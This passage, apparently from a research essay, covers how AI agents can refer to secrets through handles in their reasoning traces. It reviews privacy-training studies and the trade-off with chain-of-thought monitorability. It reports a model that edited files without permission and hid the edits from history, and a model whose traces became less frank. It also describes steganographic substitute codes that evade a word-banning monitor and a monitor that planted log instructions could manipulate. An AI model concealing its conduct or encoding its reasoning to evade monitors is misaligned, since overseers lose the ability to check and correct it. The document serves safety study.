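Sometimes an overseer can't tell whether a secret affected a decision even when the trace includes its value. In one of OpenAI's medical tests, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in the trace looked independent of that opinion. The researchers could detect the influence because they had changed what they told the model. An operator who suspects that a confidential fact is affecting decisions may likewise have to run the task with and without the fact and compare the results.

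### Who should be able to look up a handle

#### Matching by software

The easiest remedy is a program that compares the agent's commands and outgoing messages with a list of registered values and reports the handle of any value it finds. A monitor can then learn, without seeing either key, that a request labelled PAY_KEY_STAGING contained PAY_KEY_PROD. The program can also decode common formats before it searches. A persuasive excuse can't change its output, as it might a language model's.

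A program that searches logs for a list of known values will miss values disguised in ways its designers didn't anticipate, and it can't judge whether a diagnosis justified a decision. It can search for a newly discovered fact only if the software registers each item as the agent's tools return it. Short values also cause false matches. A given four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a random four-digit number. If a log contains 20,000 such numbers and the list contains 500 different PINs, the program will report about 1,000 matches by chance.

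The list is also an attractive target because anyone who steals it gets every secret at once. For credentials, the operator can limit the added risk by running the comparison inside the secrets manager, which already holds the values. Confidential facts may not already be stored in one place, so listing them would create a new collection of sensitive data.

#### A trusted monitor

The operator could instead let a monitor look up handles. An overseer needs some form of this access when it has to decide whether a confidential fact supports the agent's action. For example, a pharmacist reviewing the agent's work has to read the customer's note to know whether holding the order was right.

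Letting a language model monitor look up secrets creates new risks. The monitor reads text that outsiders may have influenced, so an attacker could plant instructions in a log file to make it reveal what it has looked up. It may also copy values into its own reasoning trace, as other models do, and someone must then decide who may read that trace. The danger grows with the amount of activity the monitor covers. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, internally and for outside customers. A monitor on that scale with unrestricted lookup rights would be one of the most valuable targets in the system.

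The operator can reduce this exposure by allowing a lookup only after a serious flag. In OpenAI's simulation, this rule would have kept the monitor away from the secrets in more than 99.9% of tasks.

However, this restriction does nothing about a mislabelled handle, because overseers have no reason to investigate a trace that looks innocent. It is better to run the matching program on every task and reserve lookups for flagged tasks. Each lookup should reveal only the secret requested, and a separate log should record who asked for it and why.

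The agent must not control the list that connects handles to values. If it could reassign PAY_KEY_STAGING to the production key, the matching program would confirm the agent's false account. When an agent has to name a secret it has just found, software should record the name and the value's source and prevent the agent from changing the entry later.

#### Redacted copies for everyone else

The contractor who looks after the pharmacy's log archive needs only the version with handles. The ordinary trace is already that version if the agent wrote handles from the start. If the agent wrote values, the operator has to make a redacted copy and guard the original, and the redaction will have the errors typical of any filter.

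People who see only the redacted copy can't investigate the three exceptions themselves. This matters most for outside auditors, who may already have limited access. The AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's interface didn't consistently supply summaries of Astra's reasoning, and that up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. The institute warned that such gaps could undermine oversight that relies on the summaries. An auditor who isn't allowed to see values should at least get a trace that preserves the five facts, and should be able to submit questions to the matching program.

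At the pharmacy, the payments engineer could look up the payment keys, and the pharmacist could look up customers' notes. Neither needs access to the other's secrets. The security team could look up both during an investigation, while the archive contractor and other agents would see only the handles.

### Confidentiality and concealment

An agent can legitimately keep a secret from a user. Anthropic tests whether models can do this by giving them a password and telling them never to reveal it. Another model then tries to extract the password over a long conversation, and the tested model should keep it secret. Anthropic runs 50 separate attempts for each model.

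An early version of Mythos Preview, by contrast, found a way to edit files that it had no permission to edit, and made sure the changes wouldn't appear in the project's history. The model was hiding its own conduct from the people who would use that history to check its work. OpenAI similarly says that deception is a special concern because people can no longer properly supervise a model that gives a false account of what it has done.

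An agent can keep data confidential without saying anything false. If a customer asks the pharmacy's agent for someone else's order, it can say that it can't share other customers' records. If it claims that there are no such records, it deceives the customer and may also mislead an overseer who later reads the conversation.

An operator may have good reason to tell an agent to hide a key's value from users and most of the operator's staff, but it has much less reason to hide the key's use from a monitor, because a handle already protects the value. If the secret's name would reveal too much, the agent can use a neutral label. Telling the agent to omit the use entirely gives the secret no further protection and removes information the monitor needs to detect misuse.

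The distinction is harder to apply when the user is also the agent's only supervisor, as often happens in coding. The user may not be entitled to see every credential on the system, but still needs to know which ones the agent wants to use. In the Slack case, the agent could have written, "I found SLACK_BOT_TOKEN in the service's settings. May I use it to read the messages?" That would have kept the token confidential and left the decision to the user.

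## Training a model to reason with handles, and the cost in task performance

Models rarely keep secrets out of their traces when an operator tells them to, as Green and colleagues and Otroshi Shahreza both found, so researchers have tried training them to do it. The training can work well, but in one study the number of mathematics problems that the most improved model answered correctly fell by more than a third. It's unclear whether the trained models use handles or just stop mentioning the secrets.

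### Editing the trace before the answer

Green and colleagues measured how much task performance a model loses when it reasons with placeholders it has not been trained to use. In their procedure, RANA (Reason, Anonymise, Answer), the model writes its trace as usual, and software stops it just before it answers. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, finds the personal data in the trace, and the software replaces each item with a placeholder. The first model then continues from the edited trace and writes its answer.

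The researchers scored the answers on utility and privacy. Utility is the share of items the model disclosed out of those it should have disclosed. Privacy is the share of answers that revealed nothing inappropriate. On average, utility fell by 8.13 percentage points and privacy rose by 3.13.

| Model | Utility without RANA | Utility with RANA | Privacy without RANA | Privacy with RANA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
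| R1-Llama-8B | 85% | 72% | 72% | 78% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 85% | 70% | 89% | 92% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 82% | 67% | 88% | 92% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 76% | 64% | 92% | 94% |
| QwQ-32B | 80% | 78% | 87% | 87% |
| s1-32B | 77% | 67% | 86% | 86% |
| s1.1-32B | 86% | 83% | 68% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 66% | 95% | 95% |

Green and colleagues believe the placeholders made most of these models more cautious about sharing anything. This is plausible, because the prompt still contained every value in the user's profile. A model with a placeholder for the user's age in its trace may treat it as a sign to withhold the age, even from a doctor. If so, much of the drop in task performance comes from a misunderstanding that training could correct.

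Privacy didn't change for QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers ran another experiment to find out why. They put "Female" in the user's profile, let the model reason, and changed the word to "Woman" wherever it appeared in the trace. Then they checked which word the model used in its answer. They did the same with two ways of writing a phone number, and repeated both tests with the versions swapped in case a model preferred one of them. Most models tended to copy the version in the prompt, and QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 did so most consistently. Placeholders in the trace make little difference to a model that takes its data from the prompt. This doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1's utility rose by 5 points, or why s1-32B's fell by 10 points with no change in privacy.

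RANA edits the trace only after the model has finished reasoning with the actual values. It therefore measures how much performance drops when the model answers from a trace with placeholders. Reasoning with placeholders from the start could reduce performance by more or less.

### Fine-tuning on sanitised traces

Das and colleagues trained models on examples of reasoning that avoids personal data. Their training set has 350 medical and financial questions, each with an answer and a reasoning trace that redacts, abstracts or obscures the sensitive details. In one example, a user asks for a patient's home address and insurance number. In the trace, the model concludes that it must refuse, and it repeats neither detail. In another example, the user asks for a patient's age. The researchers didn't treat age as identifying, so the trace includes it but nothing else about the patient.

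The researchers fine-tuned five open models on this set, adjusting 0.1% to 1% of each model's parameters. For comparison, they gave the same models, without fine-tuning, a long prompt with instructions to replace identifying details with labels such as [PERSON] and [ADDRESS] and to reason only with the labels. The test questions included some that needed personal data, some that didn't, and some designed to manipulate the model into revealing it. GPT-4o-mini scored every reply from 0 to 100 for the privacy of its trace and the correctness of its answer.

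| Model | Privacy: untrained | Privacy: fine-tuned | Privacy: long prompt | Utility: untrained | Utility: fine-tuned | Utility: long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.1 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 60.2 | 82.5 | 80.2 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 98.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5 | 91.7 | 79.9 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 95.7 |
| Phi-4 | 84.6 | 90.4 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 96.4 | 95.2 |
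| QwQ-32B | 77.6 | 81.7 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 97.7 |

Das and colleagues conclude from the privacy scores that prompts work better for the stronger models and fine-tuning for the weaker ones. But they also measured the share of each trace that consisted of personal data, and by this measure fine-tuning did better for every model. With GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuning cut the share from 5.0% to less than 0.1%, while the long prompt raised it to 5.8%, even though the judge gave the prompted model the better privacy score. However, the researchers acknowledge that their rules for finding personal data make mistakes, and the reduction they report for QwQ-32B is impossible because it is larger than the starting amount.

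The utility scores are encouraging, since no model lost more than 3.3 points. However, the untrained models all scored above 97, so the questions were probably easy. The loss could be large on tasks that take long reasoning.

### Training models to obey instructions about their traces

In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) took a less direct approach. They expected that a model that had learned to follow any instruction about its reasoning trace would also follow an instruction to keep a password out of it. To test this, they used training data with no privacy content.

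The training data started as school mathematics problems with DeepSeek-R1's solutions. A second model rewrote each reasoning trace to follow an instruction about its format, style or type of reasoning. One instruction was to write a dialogue between named speakers, and another was to reason by eliminating possibilities step by step. For a problem about how many tissues are left in some boxes, the instruction was to think like Yoda, and the trace begins, "First, calculate you must the total of tissues, hmm?" The smallest training set had 1,000 examples like these. Sets of 2,000 and 3,000 added instructions about the answer, or about both the trace and the answer.

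The training produced adapters, small sets of extra parameters that software can attach to a model or remove. Puerto and colleagues trained 18 adapters for each of six models and found that those that best controlled the trace usually made the answers worse at following instructions. On a general test of instruction-following, the best trace adapter for Qwen 3 14B raised instruction-following in the trace from 38% to 68% but cut it in the answer from 90% to 54%.

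The researchers solved this by using two adapters for each reply, a method they call Staged Decoding. The model writes its trace with the adapter that is best for traces, and the software then switches to the one that is best for answers. With this method, Qwen 3 14B scored 68% in the trace and 87% in the answer. The switch took about 13 milliseconds.

#### Two privacy tests

In PasswordEval, a model is given a piece of confidential information and a password, and must release the information only to a user who supplies the password. In this version, the model must never write the password, and may write the information in its answer but not in its trace. The model succeeds if it gives the information to a user with the right password.

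PEEP consists of 2,062 real conversations between users and chatbots, with the private details marked. The model has to help the user without repeating those details in the trace or the answer, and GPT-5 nano rates its help from 1 to 5.

The researchers searched the replies for the exact secrets, so a privacy score of 100 would mean that none appeared. They also tested the models on 332 mathematics problems, many from competitions. In each pair of figures below, the first is for the untrained model and the second is for the model with Staged Decoding.

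| Model | PasswordEval: privacy | PasswordEval: success | PEEP: privacy | PEEP: helpfulness | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 42.1 → 22.6 | 56.0 → 57.0 | 35.1 → 43.4 | 3.28 → 3.62 | 28.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 41.2 → 54.1 | 78.4 → 61.6 | 46.1 → 67.0 | 3.98 → 3.82 | 40.8 → 21.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 41.1 → 85.1 | 80.1 → 80.6 | 52.5 → 65.7 | 4.29 → 3.97 | 41.0 → 22.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 41.2 → 93.1 | 73.3 → 83.1 | 56.4 → 87.9 | 4.28 → 4.20 | 45.0 → 28.0 |
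| Phi 4 3.8B | 27.1 → 51.7 | 64.4 → 59.8 | 40.0 → 74.0 | 2.96 → 2.80 | 34.9 → 19.6 |
| Phi 4 14B | 74.4 → 90.4 | 48.7 → 49.9 | 48.5 → 76.8 | 4.30 → 3.69 | 40.7 → 25.8 |

Privacy improved in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by more than 20 points on average in each test. This is strong evidence that models leak secrets in their traces partly because they follow instructions poorly there, and that training on unrelated instructions can help.

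#### Qwen 3 14B

Qwen 3 14B improved most. Its overall privacy score on PasswordEval rose from 41.2 to 93.1. Nearly all of the improvement was in the trace, where the score rose from 11.8 to 90.0. Its answers scored above 99 both before and after.

In one example, the model had to protect the keyword "HeritageRevive". The untrained model wrote in its trace, "The keyword is 'HeritageRevive', but I can't mention it." The trained model wrote only that it couldn't share any details because the user hadn't given the password.

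The model also seems to have become better at the task, with success rising from 73.3% to 83.1%. But much of this gain comes from malformed replies. In each run of 1,000 prompts, the untrained model produced about 50 replies with no trace and 73 with no answer. The trained model produced none of either. If we leave out all of the malformed replies and assume that they were spread evenly over the prompts, the untrained model's success rate becomes

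73.25 / (1 − 0.122) ≈ 83.4%,

which is slightly better than the trained model's. If we leave out only the replies with no answer, it becomes 79.0%. Training therefore did little or nothing for the model's ability to check a password and release the information, but it didn't damage that ability either. Puerto and colleagues trace most malformed replies to the compressed, 4-bit versions of the models they used.

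In mathematics, by contrast, the trained model's accuracy fell from 45.0% to 28.0%. Operators who want an agent to write code or analyse data would probably find a loss that large unacceptable.

#### Where the training failed

The smallest model, Qwen 3 1.7B, got worse on PasswordEval, mostly because it started putting passwords in its answers. The privacy score for its answers fell from 74.2 to 23.3. Puerto and colleagues suspect that such a small model handles the switch between adapters poorly. However, the trace adapter scored only 19.7 without the switch, so that adapter seems a likelier cause.

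The larger models also had some privacy losses that the overall scores don't show. On PEEP, five of the six models repeated more private details in their answers after training, and Phi 4 14B's score for answers fell from 96.6 to 81.9. A business that shows customers only the answers could be worse off with the trained model.

After training, Qwen 3 8B left its reasoning trace empty in about 58% of its PEEP replies, although the share varied a great deal between runs. The untrained model never did this on PEEP. The researchers excluded these replies from the privacy scores. An empty trace can't leak confidential data, but it also leaves a monitor without any reasoning to check.

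The training offered only modest protection against attackers. Puerto and colleagues tried Green's attack on the PEEP conversations, telling the model to repeat its reasoning in its answer. Under this attack, training raised the privacy score for Qwen 3 14B's answers from 31.7 to 41.8. Three of the six models did significantly better after training, but Phi 4 14B did significantly worse.

### Steering and reinforcement learning

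Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, reduced leaks without any training by altering the model's internal activity as it ran. They recorded the activity in the model's last layer just before it started to reason, and averaged it separately for prompts that led to leaks and prompts that didn't. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, associated with leaking. They then changed the activity h on new prompts to

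h′ = h + λv,

where λ sets the size of the change and has to be negative to move the model away from leaking.

On 2,912 test prompts, the share of QwQ-32B's traces that leaked fell from 72.7% to 59.5%, and its utility score rose slightly. Llama 3.1 8B's share fell from 38.5% to 31.6%, but its utility score also fell, from 0.758 to 0.710. A third model, with 1.5 billion parameters, leaked less but scored only about 0.11 for utility, so it could hardly do the task in the first place. These improvements are modest, and Batra and colleagues took the prompts for finding the direction from the same benchmark as the test prompts, so we don't know whether the direction would work for other kinds of secret.

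Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to judge what they should share. A model booking a hotel room, for example, should give the guest's name and dates but not her prescriptions. The reward for each reply was

R = (required items included / all required items) − (restricted items included / all restricted items),

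or −1 if the reply didn't have the proper format. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of replies that included everything required and nothing restricted rose from 29.7% to 48.4%.

The gains carried over only partly to a separate benchmark of agents using tools such as email and Slack. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that Qwen2.5-7B's leak rate fell from 50.3% to 33.7%, while its helpfulness rose slightly, from 1.99 to 2.08 out of 3. Llama 3.1 8B's leak rate didn't improve.

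This training didn't teach the models to keep secrets out of their traces, because the reward depended only on the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, Lan's dissertation, includes a case in which a user wants to email his family about a friend's new job. After 2,400 steps of training, the model still writes in its trace that the friend will earn $120,000 a year. It then reasons that the family doesn't need to know this and leaves it out of the email, but anyone who can read the trace can see the salary.

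### Which tasks lose performance

The largest losses were in mathematics, where all six of Puerto's models dropped by 14 to 19 points. These problems contain no secrets, so the models can't have failed because they were avoiding a value they needed. The trace adapter is responsible, since Qwen 3 14B scored 45.6% with the answer adapter alone. Puerto and colleagues attribute the losses to the small training set and to a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions that other researchers have also observed.

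Performance may also have dropped because the training examples solve school problems in a few lines. A competition problem may take a long trace with several false starts, and a model that has learned to write short, stylised traces may give up too early. The test problems also came with instructions about how to write, and a model that applies these to its reasoning may reason less well. If either explanation is right, better training data could prevent much of the drop.

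Models can also perform worse by becoming too cautious, as most of them did with RANA. Lan and colleagues saw something similar when they merely told models to consider whether each item was appropriate to share. In Microsoft's figures, Mistral 7B's helpfulness fell from 1.78 to 1.17 with this prompt, then rose to 1.84 after reinforcement learning. It probably recovered because the reward penalised the model for leaving out required items as well as for including restricted ones.

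Puerto and colleagues also tried RANA on their own tests, replacing every marked secret in the finished trace. On PasswordEval, RANA cut success by 5 to 11 points for five of the six models. Qwen 3 14B succeeded in 65.5% of cases when software edited its traces, compared with 83.1% when it was trained to write traces without the secrets. This suggests that a model can work well from a trace without the secrets if it wrote the trace itself. Model size seems to matter, though, because Qwen 3 4B did better with RANA than with training.

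On PEEP, RANA hardly affected helpfulness, but training lowered it for five of the six models, partly because the instructions ban private details from the answer as well as the trace. In one example, a user wants to reply to an email from someone called Young but tells the model not to disclose the name. The trained model's reply ends "Best, []", which the user has to fill in. An agent that kept the name out of its trace but could put it in the email wouldn't leave this blank.

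Handles seem most likely to cause errors in tasks that require detailed work on a secret value, but none of these studies tested such tasks. To check whether plum-Tractor-58 has at least 16 characters, a model might write out the characters and count them. If it can't write them out, it may well get the answer wrong.

An agent that only passes a password to a program should perform almost as well with a handle as with the password itself. This is still a prediction, because none of the studies measured how well a trained agent completes a long job such as deploying the pharmacy's website.

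### Omitting a value and using a handle

A model can improve nearly all of these privacy scores by leaving a value out, whether or not it writes anything in its place. Puerto and colleagues searched for exact secrets, Das and colleagues counted personal data, and Batra and colleagues used a model to look for leaks. On all three measures, "I'll run the test again" scores as well as "I'll run the test with PAY_KEY_PROD".

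The published examples don't settle whether the trained models use handles. Qwen 3 14B wrote "the password" instead of "HeritageRevive", and a reader can tell which password it means because the task has only one. If the pharmacy's agent wrote "the key", a monitor wouldn't know whether the agent was about to charge a real card. The [PERSON] label in Das and colleagues' prompt has the same weakness.

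Puerto's method might still be a good basis for teaching models to use handles, because it trains them to follow instructions about their reasoning in general. An operator could tell such a model to refer to every key by its name in the configuration file. Nobody has reported whether the model would use the right name each time.

### A proposed training set

One untested proposal is to build a training set from pairs of tasks that involve the same secrets, where one task needs only the handle and the other needs some of the content.

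| Secret | Needs only the handle | Needs some of the content |
|---|---|---|
| PAY_KEY_STAGING and PAY_KEY_PROD | Run a test payment with the staging key | Find out whether both slots contain the same key |
| CUSTOMER_NOTE_1 | Attach the note to the order | Decide whether the order needs a pharmacist |
| DATE_OF_BIRTH | Copy the date into an insurance form | Check that the customer is at least 18 |
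| RESERVE_PRICE | Save the price in the sale record | Decide whether to accept an offer of $4,000 |

The example traces would add a fact to the handle only when the task needs it, as in "DATE_OF_BIRTH shows that she is over 18." Pairing the tasks should keep a model from learning a crude rule, such as never reading a customer's note or always quoting it.

Many tasks should include at least two secrets of the same type, so that "the key" is ambiguous. Each handle-only task should also appear several times with different secret values but an identical example trace. This would teach the model that its reasoning in such a task shouldn't depend on the value.

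#### Scoring a trace

A trace needs a score for correct reference as well as for success and leakage. Suppose the broker's log shows that the agent used secrets n times. Let c be the number of those uses that the trace names correctly, and f the number of uses that the trace describes but that never happened. Then

C = c / (n + f).

If the agent uses secrets four times, and its trace names three of these uses correctly, omits one and invents another, C is 3 / (4 + 1) = 0.6. The score should count forbidden uses the same way as permitted ones, so that an agent never gains by leaving one out of its trace.

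With U for success and L for leakage, both between 0 and 1, the total score could be

R = U + 0.5C − 0.5L.

The weights are only a starting point. For the pharmacy's database login, the three traces from the beginning would score as follows, assuming that the login works each time:

| What the agent writes | U | C | L | Total | Total without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The password is plum-Tractor-58. I'll log in with that and widen the column." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
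| "I'll log in with DB_PASSWORD and widen the column." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| "I'll widen the column." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without C, the trace with the handle and the trace that doesn't mention the password get the same score.

To measure L for confidential facts, developers need a test that catches paraphrases. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), a second model reads the messages an agent sends to the other side in a negotiation and tries to infer the private facts. The same method would work here if the second model saw only the trace. When a task needs some of the confidential content, L should count only what the trace reveals beyond that. *Loyal Agents* also points out that an agent can leak less by saying less, and may then get less done, which is a good reason to score success separately.

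Training a model on long tasks requires a score for each step. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) trained research agents whose runs often involved more than 30 model calls. Rewarding only the final result made training unstable, so the paper rewarded individual stages, such as choosing the right document. A training set for handles could similarly score each use of a secret when it happens.

Developers could use these scores to select training data instead of as rewards in reinforcement learning. They would generate many attempts at each task, then fine-tune a model on the successful ones with perfect reference and no leakage. Puerto and colleagues preferred fine-tuning partly because reinforcement learning that constrains a trace may make the trace less useful to monitors.

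#### Measuring the cost of handles

Puerto's results show why such an experiment needs a comparison group. Their models got worse at mathematics, but we can't tell how much of the loss came from training on a small set of short, stylised traces. Developers should therefore train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with handles in its example traces and the other with values. If both copies get worse at mathematics, the fine-tuning is to blame. The cost of handles is the difference

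U(trained with values) − U(trained with handles),

measured separately for each kind of task.

Both training sets should also include difficult mathematics and coding problems with ordinary, full-length traces, so that the models keep reasoning at length. The test should use types of secret and handle names that neither copy was trained on, because a model could memorise DB_PASSWORD without learning what a handle is for.

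If handles work as intended, the two copies should do equally well on mathematics and on tasks that need only the handle. Any difference should appear in tasks that need some of the content it stands for, and should be largest in those where a short answer from a tool isn't enough, such as bargaining over the van or advising a customer who takes warfarin.

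## Whether such training makes reasoning harder to monitor

Teaching an agent to keep passwords out of its reasoning trace might also make it better at keeping out evidence of misbehaviour. The argument for this has three premises:

1. To write DB_PASSWORD where it would otherwise write plum-Tractor-58, a model has to control what goes into its trace.
2. Control that a model learns for one purpose spreads to other purposes.
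3. A model with more control over its trace reveals less to monitors.

If all three are true, developers who train agents to use handles protect secrets but make the agents harder to oversee. The argument is much stronger against training a model to follow any instruction about its trace, as Puerto and colleagues did, than against training it only to call each secret by its listed name, which is all the pharmacy's agent needs to do. But the narrower training is untested, so developers would have to check its effect on monitoring before relying on it.

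### A defect or a safeguard

Privacy researchers such as Puerto and colleagues treat models' poor control of their reasoning traces as a defect, because a model that can't follow instructions about its reasoning can't follow an instruction to leave out a password. OpenAI took the opposite view in March 2026 in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, calling low controllability "a feature, not a bug" because a model that can't reshape its trace on request probably can't disguise it from a monitor.

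OpenAI based this on CoT-Control, a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. The 13 models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their traces. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

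Larger models had somewhat more control, and all models had less when they reasoned for longer. In one small open model, the score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

The instruction to avoid keywords is very similar to one a privacy researcher would want a model to follow. A model that can solve a chemistry problem without writing "oxygen" can presumably process a customer's order without writing "warfarin". But CoT-Control doesn't record whether the model replaced the keyword with a clear label or stopped mentioning the subject. An agent that had learned to use such labels might therefore score higher on this instruction without hiding anything a monitor needs.

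OpenAI acknowledges that the test is only a proxy. It measures whether models obey users' instructions about their reasoning, whereas the real worry is a model that hides its own aims. OpenAI proposed using the scores as an early warning and said it didn't know whether they would stay low.

### GPT-6 Astra

The scores had risen sharply by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Both OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute compared it with earlier models:

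| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that followed the instruction (OpenAI, traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Traces that followed the instruction (AI Security Institute) | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem solved without written reasoning (AI Security Institute) | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The minutes in the last row measure the difficulty of problems the model solves half the time. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

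The 60.9% is not directly comparable with the 15.4% from March, because the March scores cover traces of every length and short traces are easier to control. The three models in the first row can be compared fairly, since they all wrote traces of similar length. The figures describe the September release and may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November.

In one example, OpenAI asked each model a trivia question about an official's nickname and told it to think about something else in its trace. The two older models thought about the question anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by the window, then answered correctly. It could do this because it only had to recall a name and didn't need the trace to work out the answer. It would have been much harder to keep a long calculation out of the trace.

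Astra was also harder to monitor when nobody asked it to hide anything. A monitor that read only the trace did worse with Astra than with Sol at most trace lengths, although the gap narrowed as traces got longer. Most of the difference came from Astra's shorter traces, some empty or nearly empty, which left out the evidence the monitor needed. Astra's wording was also sometimes less frank. On coding tasks with no legitimate solution, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra described much the same workaround as ordinary modular code. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

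Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, a co-author of the March post, wrote after Astra's release that he was "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability, The Stack reported. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in the AI Security Institute's tests, some faster than the institute had expected.

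### Other reasons for Astra's shorter traces

Astra gained control over its reasoning trace at the same time as it became able to solve harder problems without writing anything down. Either change could have made Astra harder to monitor. The shorter traces fit the second explanation well, since a model that needs less written reasoning will tend to write less.

Several features of a model's design and training affect how much it can do without written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models could do more if their base model had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, or if their architecture was changed in certain ways. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also found a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability, and cited reports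 that Astra is a looped transformer. A looped, or recurrent, model passes its internal activity through the same layers several times, so it can do more work before it writes each word.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its trace. But the architecture could still have lowered monitorability by reducing the need for written reasoning without affecting control. OpenAI found that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, whereas in March it had seen control decrease in the small open model. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on Astra's traces during that training.

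Astra is therefore weak evidence that control makes models harder to monitor. But it shows that control can rise a lot even when nobody trains a model to protect secrets. OpenAI has since found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase it. Developers who avoid handles to keep reasoning monitorable may lose that monitorability anyway and still have passwords in their traces.

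### Whether control spreads

Puerto and colleagues use mathematics exercises to train models to protect passwords better, so their method works only if control over reasoning learned on one task carries over to another. Anyone who recommends the method for privacy has to accept that the same training might help a model leave other things out of its reasoning.

Control doesn't always carry over to new kinds of instruction so easily. In its March tests, OpenAI used software to search for prompts that made models better at controlling their reasoning traces. The prompts it found worked on the kinds of instruction used in the search, but did little for others, such as leaving out the spaces between words. Unlike a prompt, however, training changes the model's parameters, so it may well have broader effects.

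*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained in general control over their reasoning revealed less to monitors, even when nobody told them to hide anything. This is the best evidence for the objection because it connects control directly to monitorability, without the other changes that came with Astra.

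But a model may not need this kind of control to use handles. Controllability is the ability to change a trace on request. A model that always writes the handle DB_PASSWORD, whether or not anyone asks it to, has a habit, like a model that reasons in English. It could still be unable to write in lowercase, leave out a keyword or think about a ceramic mug when told to. Developers who want the habit without the wider skill should therefore show the model a list of handles and traces that use them, and leave instructions about the trace out of their training prompts.

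The objection doesn't apply to credentials that a broker keeps from the model, since the agent then has nothing but the reference to write.

### Penalties and private codes

Developers could also penalise a model whenever a secret appears in its trace. This is riskier than showing it good examples, because the model may find its own way to avoid the penalty. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) showed how this can happen in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*. Steganographic reasoning is reasoning that a model uses but hides in its text from a particular monitor.

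In their coin-flip task, a model with 3 billion parameters is told which side of a coin is up at the start. It then reads a list of flips, each described only as landing on the same side as the previous one or the opposite side, and must work out the final side. It does this far more reliably if it writes down the side after each flip.

The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning with the reward

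r = r_task − p_CoT − p_length.

A correct answer in the right format earned an r_task of 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. The penalty on the trace was

p_CoT = 1 − e^(−kn),

where n counts the banned words and k was 0.075. The banned words were at first "Heads" and "Tails", and later included "Head", "Tail", "H" and "T". The length penalty, p_length, was 2 for any response of 30 tokens or fewer, to stop the model from escaping the other penalty by writing nothing.

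Suppose the model names the side of the coin eight times, and only the full words "Heads" and "Tails" count. The formulas then give these rewards:

| What the model does | r_task | p_CoT | p_length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in plain words and answers correctly | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Writes almost nothing and guesses | 0.55 on average | 0 | 2 | −1.45 on average |
| Reasons with substitute symbols and answers correctly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

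The model's best strategy is to keep reasoning without the banned words. In a successful run, it replaced "Heads" with "R" and "Tails" with "L". In other runs, it used "S" and "D", or "P" and "D". It didn't find such a code easily, and only one of the three runs in the final experiment succeeded.

Skaf and colleagues tested whether the model was using its symbols by writing the beginning of the trace themselves on 320 problems. The model was right 98% of the time when it wrote the whole trace, and also when they supplied only the words "Flip 1:". Adding an "R" after those words lowered its accuracy to 56%, and adding an "L" lowered it to 55%.

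This is about what we would expect if the model used the symbols to reason. A fixed symbol is wrong for roughly half the problems. Each flip is described relative to the last, so a model that relies on a wrong symbol will carry the error through to its final answer.

Another experiment is closer to the privacy problem. A different model answered questions about what characters in stories knew and believed, and the researchers penalised it for writing certain characters' names in its trace. It learned to use substitutes such as nicknames, including for names that had never appeared in training. Its answers got worse when it first cut back on names, then recovered as it adopted the substitutes.

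These experiments used small models and a monitor that only searched for banned words. A person or a language model could probably guess that "R" and "L" meant the two sides of a coin. OpenAI also says in its *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra that it has seen no evidence of the model concealing reasoning within ordinary text. Still, the experiments show that penalising a word doesn't necessarily remove the thought behind it, which is reason enough to be careful about penalising passwords.

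### A private code and a declared handle

The symbol "R" is much like a handle: it stands for one thing, keeps the same meaning throughout the task and avoids the forbidden word. The substitutes for names even extended to new people, which a developer would want from an agent that works with customers' records. But "R" and a handle differ in who besides the agent knows what the label means.

| | A private code | A declared handle |
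|---|---|---|
| Example | "The garden one" for plum-Tractor-58 | DB_PASSWORD |
| Who chooses the label | The model, during training or as it reasons | The operator or its software, before the agent uses the secret |
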